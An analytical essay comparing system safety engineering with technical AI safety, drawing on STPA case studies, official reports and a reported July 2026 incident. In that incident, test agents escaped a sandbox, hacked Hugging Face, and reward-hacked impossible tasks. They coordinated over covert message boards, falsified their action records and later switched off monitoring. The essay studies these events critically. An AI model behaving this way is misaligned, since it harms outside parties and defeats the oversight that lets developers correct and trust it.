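The first case study, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), concerned US states' databases of prescriptions for addictive drugs. In many states, software uses these records to score each patient's risk of misusing drugs, and doctors and pharmacists see the score before they prescribe or dispense. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School described this analysis in more detail in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023) and added one of police face recognition. They had no access to the scoring software, so they relied on manuals, laws and published research.

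The team noticed that the states wanted to prevent addiction and overdoses, but the score was designed to reduce *diversion*, the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. These goals can conflict. A doctor who worries about her own record may turn away a patient with a high score, and the patient may then buy something more dangerous on the street. Jatho and colleagues pointed out that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the databases, while overdose deaths rose. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because illegally made fentanyl was spreading during some of those years.

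The team listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions for face recognition. They treated the developers as controllers too, so an early project decision could count as unsafe, such as failing to define any measure of success that included the software's effects on society.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, chose three systems that work in very different ways. Dutch researchers were developing a simple statistical model to warn doctors that a premature baby might have a blood infection. Canadian researchers were developing an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses by trial and error. The third was an image generator that artists use to plan videos.

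Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that they could follow the ordinary steps of STPA but had to adapt them. On most control diagrams, a component either controls something or is controlled. The infection alarm could be either, depending on the hospital. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it only gives them information, but if the hospital requires them to order a blood test whenever it sounds, it effectively controls them. The analysts also had to allow for a system whose abilities change after the analysis, for example when developers retrain the model but leave the old safeguards in place. They collected these adaptations in a guideline called PHASE, which they improved after trying it with students on a graduate course.

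A more basic obstacle is that engineers have no full written specification to check a machine learning model against. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explained to the US Navy in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that developers specify the model's behavior only implicitly, by choosing its training data and objective. STPA partly avoids this problem because analysts can specify which states would be dangerous without predicting everything the model will do. But when Rismani and colleagues studied the image generator, they drew the boundaries of their analysis around how people build and use the model, because its developers had little insight into what it had learned and little control over it.

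Engineers outside this circle have also used STPA on software that learns, and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys their work. Dobbe and four colleagues at Delft University of Technology published an empirical study, *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024). The university's summary, TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer*, advises civil servants to decide which accidents they want to prevent before they design a system. It also repeats the warning about drift and recommends that officials keep reviewing safety in their evaluations. This advice from system safety is sensible, but a government office would have to follow it for some years before anyone could tell how much it helped.

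### Did the analysts find anything new?

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between methods in *Beyond the ML Model*, applying both STPA and failure mode analysis to an image generator at three stages of its life. To prepare, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. Each analysis of one stage then took the lead author ten to twelve hours.

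| Stage | Ways to fail, from failure mode analysis | Unsafe control actions, from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The contents of the lists are more informative than their equal totals, because several of the lists were deliberately incomplete. With both methods, the lead author noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign languages from the training data might also remove new English words. Marginalised groups coin many of these words, so the finished product might serve artists from those groups badly. Only STPA identified possible problems between teams. The people responsible for safety might send their requirements too late for the engineers to build the filters, or the engineers might never see what the filter on finished images was blocking.

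System safety engineers would expect their method to find hazards like these. But the same person led both analyses, so an idea from one could easily have influenced the other. The analysts also had to assume how the company divided its work, so the late requirements are a plausible problem in an imaginary company. Rismani and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and acknowledged that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't happened yet.

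The two methods also differ in what they offer a team that can't fix everything. In failure mode analysis, an analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity ($S$), its likelihood ($O$) and the difficulty of detecting it ($D$), and multiplies the scores:

$$\text{risk priority number} = S \times O \times D$$

The score tells the team what to work on first, but it can mislead them. A rare catastrophe might score $10 \times 1 \times 5 = 50$, the same as a common nuisance at $2 \times 5 \times 5$. People in the interview study said they often had no idea how likely a social harm was, so the numbers might be little better than guesses. STPA doesn't require likelihood estimates, but an engineer who has identified 47 unsafe actions and has time to deal with ten must find another way to choose.

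Jatho and colleagues made a stronger claim for STPA: the STPA team noticed in the first steps of its analysis that the drug score had the wrong target, while other researchers had discovered this only after a lot of work. The comparison is unfair to the earlier researchers because the team had used their publications to prepare, and a problem is much easier to find when you have read about it.

The team also took its figures on the score's errors from that research. Among the 1 per cent of patients with the highest scores, only 11 per cent were people the score was meant to identify, and they made up 37 per cent of all such people. In a state with 100,000 patients, the software would put 1,000 in this group, about 890 of them by mistake, and would miss about 190 of the 300 people it should have found. STPA can alert a team to the danger of false alarms, but somebody still has to collect data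 to find out how common they are.

Rismani and colleagues argued that auditing only the infection alarm's model could miss an important hazard. The alarm might be accurate enough to pass the audit, but a doctor who misunderstood it could still make the wrong diagnosis. They are right about such an audit, but it is a weak alternative to compare with STPA. A hospital that watched doctors use the alarm for a month would probably notice the same problem without drawing a control diagram.

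Jatho and colleagues described STPA as repeatable, but only one team analysed each of their systems, and they admitted that the results depend heavily on who is on the team. They thought their sociologist was especially useful. A better test would give several independent teams the same system and the same number of hours, with some using STPA, some using failure mode analysis, and some just discussing what might go wrong. The organisers could then compare the teams' lists of problems with each other and with the incidents that users reported over the next few years.

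### From hazards to harm

These case studies could not show that STPA reduces harm, because that would require changing a system in response to an analysis and measuring what happened to people afterwards. Jatho and colleagues were outsiders working from public documents, the infection alarm and the insulin pump were still in development, and the analysis of the image generator was only an illustration.

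Supporters therefore rely on the record of other industries. In the interview study, Rismani and colleagues wrote that safety engineering had greatly reduced accidents in aerospace and medical devices. They also noted that the medical device and car industries adopted it alongside new regulations and changes in how companies worked. An AI company that adopted STPA without those changes might not get the same benefit, and might even be worse off if its managers treated a completed analysis as proof that the product was safe.

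Kroll and colleagues warned about this in 2026 and listed whether Leveson's approach carries over to AI among the open research questions. They conclude more confidently that the approach "shows substantial progress" in making AI suitable for high-consequence uses, but the case studies better support their earlier caution.

Counting rare disasters is a poor way to test a safety method, because a company can go years without one through luck. The infection alarm would be a better test case, since blood infections are common in very premature babies and hospitals already record them. Some hospitals could install the alarm as its developers designed it, while others could install it and also make the changes that an STPA analysis recommended, such as new training or a different rule about when to order a blood test. Researchers could then compare how soon babies received treatment and how many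 had unnecessary tests.

### Standards and official reports

Governments have adopted some of the vocabulary of system safety, but they rarely require its methods. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes an AI model from the AI system that contains it. The main reference point in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, which treats risk management as the whole organisation's job. According to Kroll and colleagues, the framework is voluntary and deliberately flexible, so each company must work out what it means in practice. They described the technical standards under development elsewhere as much more focused on components. They also thought that few, if any, methods in computing could identify problems that arise between a system and its surroundings.

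A large group of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI for governments. Citing the January 2025 edition and a November 2025 update, Kroll and colleagues complained that AI safety still relies mainly on technical measures, such as training models to behave as intended, testing them for known failures and adding filters. Dobbe made a similar complaint in his 2025 reply to the report.

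There are also signs of influence from safety engineering. Rismani co-wrote both the update and *From Silos to Systems*, which cites the January 2025 edition for its support of *defence in depth*, the practice of placing several safeguards between a danger and the people it could hurt. Engineers in older industries have long relied on this practice.

Defence in depth is still a more limited idea than system safety. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses one dangerous output in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand ($0.1^3 = 0.001$). But if the same team designed all three from the same mistaken list of dangers, they may all miss the same outputs, leaving the company hardly safer than with one. At Bhopal, one cost-cutting campaign weakened the staffing, the refrigeration and the alarm. A system safety engineer would ask who maintains all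 the safeguards and what could make that person neglect them together.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify confidence in critical computer systems, take another approach. They work on *assurance cases*, in which a company states exactly what it claims about a system's safety and sets out the evidence. Their 2025 paper for a conference of the UK's AI Safety Institute discusses where the assurance of AI might go wrong. According to Kroll and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby want sceptics to challenge the argument throughout, because developers easily become complacent and notice only the evidence that supports them. An STPA analysis could supply part of the evidence for such a case. Like the critics, Bloomfield and Rushby draw their lessons from older critical systems, so AI developers would still need to find out which lessons apply.

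### Six lessons from old disasters

Kroll and colleagues made the fullest recent argument from history, naming six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has yet to learn. These lessons are mostly about organisational habits, while Dobbe's seven, which came from Leveson, were mainly about how to think about safety.

| Lesson | Where organisations failed to learn it | What Kroll and colleagues see in AI |
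|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | The space shuttle Challenger | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives can outweigh safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a launch |
| Constant rush uses up the margin for error | Chernobyl; the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies race to release unfinished products |
| Managers discourage bad news | Silicon Valley Bank; Facebook | Research on harm goes through lawyers and publicists |
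| Safe components don't guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl; computer security failures | Companies rely on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility to operators | Uber's test car; Air France Flight 447; Chernobyl | A human "in the loop" takes the blame |

Silicon Valley Bank is a good example because nobody there lacked information. Its risk department ran a test with its own models, found that higher interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

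Stories like this show how a disaster can happen but are a poor guide to how likely one is. Kroll and colleagues wrote that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely" in information technology. If that is true, most companies that rush their products and dislike bad news have so far avoided a catastrophe, and a regulator can't tell from these habits alone which companies to worry about. To find that out, researchers would have to compare companies that had disasters with similar companies that didn't.

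The examples are also easy to fit to an argument. Chernobyl illustrates three of the six lessons. The submarine Scorpion sank in 1968 after the navy had cut short an overhaul, but the navy's inquiry couldn't establish the cause. Kroll and colleagues wrote that Uber's car failed to recognise a cyclist, but Elaine Herzberg was on foot and the software did detect her. The accurate account would have supported their argument better, because it includes Uber's decision to delay braking.

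The table's AI column has the least evidence behind it. Kroll and colleagues had testimony from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, who said that managers ignored internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. They didn't count how many AI companies let a safety reviewer stop a launch, or how often a reviewer had done so. The history is most useful for suggesting questions like these, which a regulator could ask and a company could answer.

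Some of their advice has better support than analogy. Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan, but psychologists have found in experiments that this has little effect when the group knows the dissenter is playing a part. The Challenger's engineers sincerely warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, but managers launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues concluded that critics need protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision.

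They also had an example from the software industry, *site reliability engineering*, which Google and other large companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service must work 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again, and a manager who wants to overrule them has to justify it. This is good evidence that a fast-moving software company can accept a rule that slows it down.

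But Google loses money and customers whenever its services fail, and it finds out within minutes. A company that sells a risk score to hospitals is paid either way and may never hear about a patient whom a doctor turned away. Kroll and colleagues recognised that companies may not accept such limits voluntarily when safety conflicts with their interests, and that regulators would then have to impose them.

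## Can the hazard lie in the model itself?

Hazard analyses, error budgets and safety departments constrain a component from the outside. Many AI safety researchers doubt that such constraints will hold for a general-purpose *agent*, a model that plans and carries out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. Leveson's gun is safe in an empty desert and stays where its owner leaves it, but an agent can change its surroundings, including its safeguards. If training has given an agent a goal that its developers don't want, it will have that goal in every hospital, bank or laboratory that uses it.

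This objection is compatible with most of what Leveson wrote about surroundings. The dispute is over whether work on the surroundings can replace work on the model. Engineers usually write safety constraints for things that don't adapt to them, such as gas under pressure or a heavy door. An agent may respond to a constraint by looking for a gap in it, so a fix to its surroundings may work only until the agent finds another gap. A fix to the model, if anyone can make one, protects every setting where the model is used.

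A technical alignment researcher, commenting on Stephen Casper's essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), wrote that without a solution to alignment, people will end up with "a recipe for summoning more and more powerful demons", and that following it will be very profitable.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI", and Dobbe has argued since at least 2023 that people who try to make a model safe misunderstand what safety is.

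### Dobbe's reply

In February 2025, Dobbe responded to the first full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, and examined two definitions in its glossary. One describes a *system* as one or more models combined with parts such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the people who use it. The other defines an AI system's *safety* as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe thought that people who start from these definitions will look for remedies among models and filters and overlook others, such as training the staff, changing their procedures or banning a use altogether.

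He credited the experts with discussing competitive pressure and how much less governments know about AI systems than the companies do. They had even recommended system safety, though not in their executive summary. But he complained that they treated the subject as technical at its core and all this as an addition.

The experts had concluded that no current method can reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Dobbe saw this as a finding about reliability, which he and Leveson distinguish from safety. His example of a safe system with an unreliable part is aviation, which uses weather forecasts. Forecasts can be wrong, but crews receive new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes. The example works because a storm doesn't adapt to the pilot's precautions, so it is less reassuring about an agent that might adapt to the precautions taken against it.

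Dobbe also objected to how the experts wrote about "unintended harm". He argued that once developers know a model malfunctions in a certain way, they can foresee the harm even if its users can't, so they are responsible for preventing it.

He concluded that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Part of his reasoning relies on defining safety as a property of whole systems, which means no model can be safe in isolation. By that definition a pocket calculator can't be safe in isolation either, so the definition gives no special reason to worry about general-purpose AI.

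Dobbe's argument from complexity gives a reason to think the hazard can lie in the model itself. He draws on what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility" in software. Programmers face no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so they can keep adding to a program until nobody understands what it should or shouldn't do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case. Companies sell these models as a base for other firms' products, which puts the people who understand a hospital or a power grid even further from the people who built the software.

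This argument is much better, but it also partly supports the objection. If the problem is that nobody can specify what a model must not do, then the problem is present wherever the model is used, so Dobbe's strongest reason for distrusting general-purpose AI is a fact about the model itself.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Dobbe had already called a safe frontier model an oxymoron in 2023, after the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. (*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.) AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece presenting his view, accused the governments involved of lending their legitimacy to the wrong agenda. It said they had focused on future superintelligence, for which it saw no evidence outside science fiction, and had left out groups that AI systems were already harming.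 It also argued that the companies' safety methods, such as training models on human feedback, had little to do with safety engineering.

The piece also opposed licensing or certifying frontier models. As a warning, it cited the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanuts contaminated with salmonella although it belonged to a certification scheme. When tests came back positive, the chief executive had staff repeat them until one was negative. Nine people died, and he went to prison. Dobbe expected AI companies to find similar ways to pass tests, while certification helped them keep their products secret.

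The scandal shows the danger of letting a company choose which results to report, but it is a poor argument against certification in general. In aviation, the critics' favourite example, regulators certify both aircraft and crews. That precedent would support certifying both a model and the hospital or airline that uses it.

An incident in July 2026 undermines the piece's claim that the real safety risks of complex models have "nothing to do with" capabilities or intelligence. OpenAI's agents broke into another company by finding previously unknown security flaws, which less capable models could not have done.

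### Using simpler models

For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe advises avoiding general-purpose AI and building something simpler that engineers can fit into a design for the whole system. If an organisation uses a general-purpose model, it should first decide what must not happen in that setting and then derive the model's requirements. He also wanted the European Union to stop dividing technical and non-technical measures between separate working groups, as it had done when drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

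A simpler tool is easier to inspect. The Dutch data protection authority could list the criteria the benefits program used to compare families and identify the unlawful one. Nobody can produce such a list for a large language model. But simple tools still harmed those families and the disabled people whose care budgets Idaho set by formula. The most harmful programs in the critics' collection of cases were narrow.

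The advice is also expensive to follow. A hospital that gives up a general-purpose model has to buy, test and maintain a separate tool for each task, and for some tasks, such as answering a patient's question in an uncommon language, there may be no good substitute. Patients would bear part of this burden. Whether the advice is worth following depends on how the alternatives perform in that hospital, which Dobbe didn't estimate.

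His advice is also for organisations that decide to use a model. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, did not decide to use the OpenAI prototype that attacked it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known weakness and has to turn that weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments but removed the filters it uses in its products, to measure the agents' full ability. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

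The table separates the agents' actions from the company's, based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared software server, and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | One team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | Traced an alert to the test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
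| 4–7 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Found another flaw, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–20 July | Regained control of the server, using material that earlier agents had left there | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement, and connected it with their own agents on 20 July |

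The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But the agents had read a paper about the test and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI hadn't installed the check, so the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack.

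METR found that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. At least a fifth of the agents it studied showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of it. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine. By agreement, they did not assess the company's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour, so evidence about what OpenAI failed to prevent comes mostly from OpenAI and the state suing it. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB could investigate Uber's managers as well as its car.

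OpenAI's account is still damaging to the company. Its responders knew in June that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders of incident detection and response did not grasp this when they dealt with the server's failure in July. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding and not on research tests like this one. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

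Hazards that arise in training are harder to attribute to either the model or the company that trains it. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded agents for exceeding their limits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and got its reward. Such behaviour became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the main model. By July the model itself behaved this way, but it had learned to do so because OpenAI was training on more tasks than it could check.

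### Was it foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Dobbe had made the same argument about foreseeable malfunctions 21 months earlier.

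The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

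If the state is right, the break-in doesn't fit well into the 2016 agenda, because a design accident has to be unexpected and OpenAI had reason by July to expect more escapes. Either way, the break-in was a loss in Leveson's sense, since Hugging Face valued its security.

But the complaint undercuts the view that the model was unimportant, because its argument that OpenAI was reckless depends on describing the models as unpredictable, deceptive and often destructive. Running a harmless model in the same leaky environment would have been careless, but it would not have led to a break-in.

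OpenAI has moved towards locating the hazard in the model itself. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company explained that it had first seen the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later understood that misaligned strategies had driven it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the company still hadn't moved far enough. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complained that OpenAI regarded the problem as mostly prosaic, which he insisted it was not.

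### A hundredfold difference

OpenAI's later experiments provide some of the best evidence that a model's surroundings affect its behavior. OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and supporting software from its products, and found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

The choice of tasks mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented much of the trouble without any change to the model.

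The hundredfold improvement also depends partly on the model's training, because instructions to stay within bounds help only if the model has been trained to tend to follow them. Running more agents can also cancel out an improvement of this size, just as a larger database makes a false match by Rekognition more likely. The figures below are invented and assume that each agent's chance of escaping is independent of the others.

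| Agents | Chance that any one of them escapes | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 86% |

The company in this example makes each agent 100 times safer but runs 100 times as many, so its overall risk is no lower than before. Real agents also aren't independent, since one that finds a way to escape can tell the others.

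There is also evidence that the model mattered. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint findings, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had meant for its products, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Nearly all the rest came from an unreleased prototype known for its persistence. Both models took the same test in the same leaky environment. The investigators did not report how many agents ran on each model or for how long, which weakens the comparison.

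### Cheating that spreads

METR also looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. They may have copied one another, or they may all have been inclined to join, and one incident isn't enough evidence to tell which.

There are signs of both. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then the share climbed rapidly. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident, because the messages drew agents away from their assigned goal.

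The critics can fairly say that this behaviour emerged from interaction. An agent tested alone would have found no message board, shared credentials or other agent asking for help, so a developer who relied on testing agents alone could have missed this part of the danger.

Yet the effect also depends on each agent's dispositions. METR found that agents joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI thinks the habit of improvising channels began in training, where its models had learned to work together through an official tool. Developers could train models to resist bad examples, limit what agents see of one another's work, or do both. To find out which works, they would have to test the same agents alone and in groups. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

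### What each side can claim

AI safety researchers predicted this kind of behaviour. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking in 2016, and OpenAI uses the same term for what its agents did. The behaviour also carried over between settings, as we would expect if the hazard were in the model itself. It appeared in May, when agents in training couldn't open files they needed for a spreadsheet or a question about proteins, and again in a test of hacking.

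The agents also got around repairs. OpenAI finished blocking the known weaknesses on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. Boone reports a more worrying example from the lawsuit, in which OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. An engineer who relies on safeguards around such a model also has to protect the safeguards from it.

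The critics can claim to explain how that behaviour led to the loss. At OpenAI, as at the Texas City refinery, people with the authority to act didn't learn what others in the organisation already knew. Raji and Dobbe also pointed out in 2020 that building a model can harm outsiders before anyone uses it. But the published evidence doesn't show why staff let the test continue in June, so it can't confirm Leveson's view that cost and competition gradually weaken safeguards.

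Some of the evidence fits both accounts equally well. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. These companies train their models in similar ways and compete for the same customers, so the incidents could come from shared faults in the models or from shared carelessness under competition.

Neither side predicted in its main texts how the agents would organise themselves. The 2016 agenda uses the example of a single robot in an office. The critics wrote about groups, but mostly groups of people who use or control software. At OpenAI, one agent handed its notes to a successor, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. The agents agreed on signals for stopping or vetoing an action, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. In Leveson's terms, the agents had built their own control structure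 inside OpenAI's and directed it toward cheating.

One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. If so, learning from past accidents, as Raji and Dobbe recommended, will be less useful than it was in aviation.

### Researchers who combine the two views

System safety allows work on the model itself, because Leveson's definition of the discipline, which Dobbe quotes, includes eliminating hazards as well as controlling them. Changing a model's training is one way to eliminate a hazard. OpenAI used an even simpler one when it shut down the prototype and locked its files away. Some AI safety researchers have meanwhile moved closer to the critics' position while remaining concerned about powerful models.

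Stephen Casper opens his essay with several quotations, including Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's statement that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not only a means to it. Casper argues that alignment would be enough only if AI's wider effects on society could not cause a catastrophe and the people in control of AI were always benevolent and responsible. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which almost always does what its owners want. Power stations rarely fail, and bombs would destroy cities as intended, so the remaining danger comes from the institutions that hold the bombs.

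Casper therefore wants the AI safety community to concentrate on making governments more capable, companies more transparent and societies better prepared for disasters. He expects this work will never end. He adds that progress on alignment can increase some risks, because a model that follows instructions well is more useful to people with bad intentions and gives companies a reason to move faster.

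In the discussion below the essay, Casper went further and wrote that alignment techniques were more likely than not good enough already. The events of July 2026 count against this, since OpenAI, a leading company, had trained a model that broke into someone else's computers to cheat on a test. Casper could answer that OpenAI had better safeguards and had left them off. His essay predicts this, because it argues that a catastrophe is unlikely to begin with people following the best practices of their time. But OpenAI left them off to find out what the model could do without them, and anyone who tests for dangerous abilities will face the same problem.

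David Krueger, who had commented on drafts of both the 2016 agenda and "Hard Choices", makes a related case in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, starting from incentives. Keeping a person involved in decisions is expensive when a machine produces results in milliseconds and a team needs weeks to discuss them. Safety from extinction is also a common good, so a company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 deaths, but the developer would bear almost none of this expected harm. This is the kind of structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

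Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger", in which partial success at alignment can be more dangerous than failure. Nobody wants to use a badly aligned model, because it doesn't do what they ask. As alignment improves, the model becomes useful and companies rush to deploy it, although they still can't trust it. The prototype in the Hugging Face incident fits this description in one respect, because the persistence that made it useful for hard problems also made it keep looking for a way out.

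Krueger expects people to connect AI systems they don't understand to other systems they don't understand, and he expects the results to be a mess. He told an audience of AI safety researchers that the AI ethics community had much of the expertise they needed, but that, as far as he could tell, nobody in AI safety understood that community well. Krueger, who was worried about extinction, also thought humanity might have to do without AI to a significant extent for a long time. Dobbe was worried about complexity instead, but he reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical settings.

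### Alignment researchers who disagree

Some of the clearest objections came from readers responding to Casper's essay, but most of what they wrote also applies to Dobbe.

In a comment, the researcher who warned about demons denied that people in the field think alignment is sufficient. The researcher said that practically every alignment researcher they could think of also talks about governance and competition between companies, and that several leading organisations had moved people or money into policy. Casper replied that he was judging the community by what it works on. The researcher answered that this was circular if he defined the community as the people working on technical problems.

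This is a fair defence of the researchers, and it would also be unfair to say that the International AI Safety Report ignores institutions. But it is a weaker defence of the field's methods, because a researcher can believe that management matters and still publish only tests of models. A company may then present those tests as evidence that its product is safe.

The same commenter argued that technical and institutional work complement each other, using the example of laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Some of them work with inadequate protection even though engineers have invented much better containment, but the invention was still worthwhile. Regulators have to make laboratories use safe methods, and others may argue that the research shouldn't happen at all, but regulators can't enforce a standard until somebody has worked out how to meet it.

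The comparison is a good argument against giving up work on models. But it doesn't refute the critics' main demand, since the laboratories in the example are dangerous because of how people run them. The two kinds of work also compete for limited money and talented people, even if they don't conflict in principle. Neither Casper nor the commenter offered a way to decide how much each should get.

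Another reader rejected the idea that the institutional challenge never ends, arguing that people could solve most coordination failures by being smarter. The reader thought that systems far more capable than humans would probably arrive within a few decades and would transform institutions, making most current worries about institutions obsolete. On this view, the most important question is whether those systems, or whoever succeeds today's humans, share our preferences, and much of that question is technical.

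Casper doubted that human institutions would lose control in this way, and warned that people can use the belief that they will to justify harmful actions. The argument also depends on getting through the intervening years safely. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to rely on existing institutions when deciding whether a warning was serious enough to stop a test.
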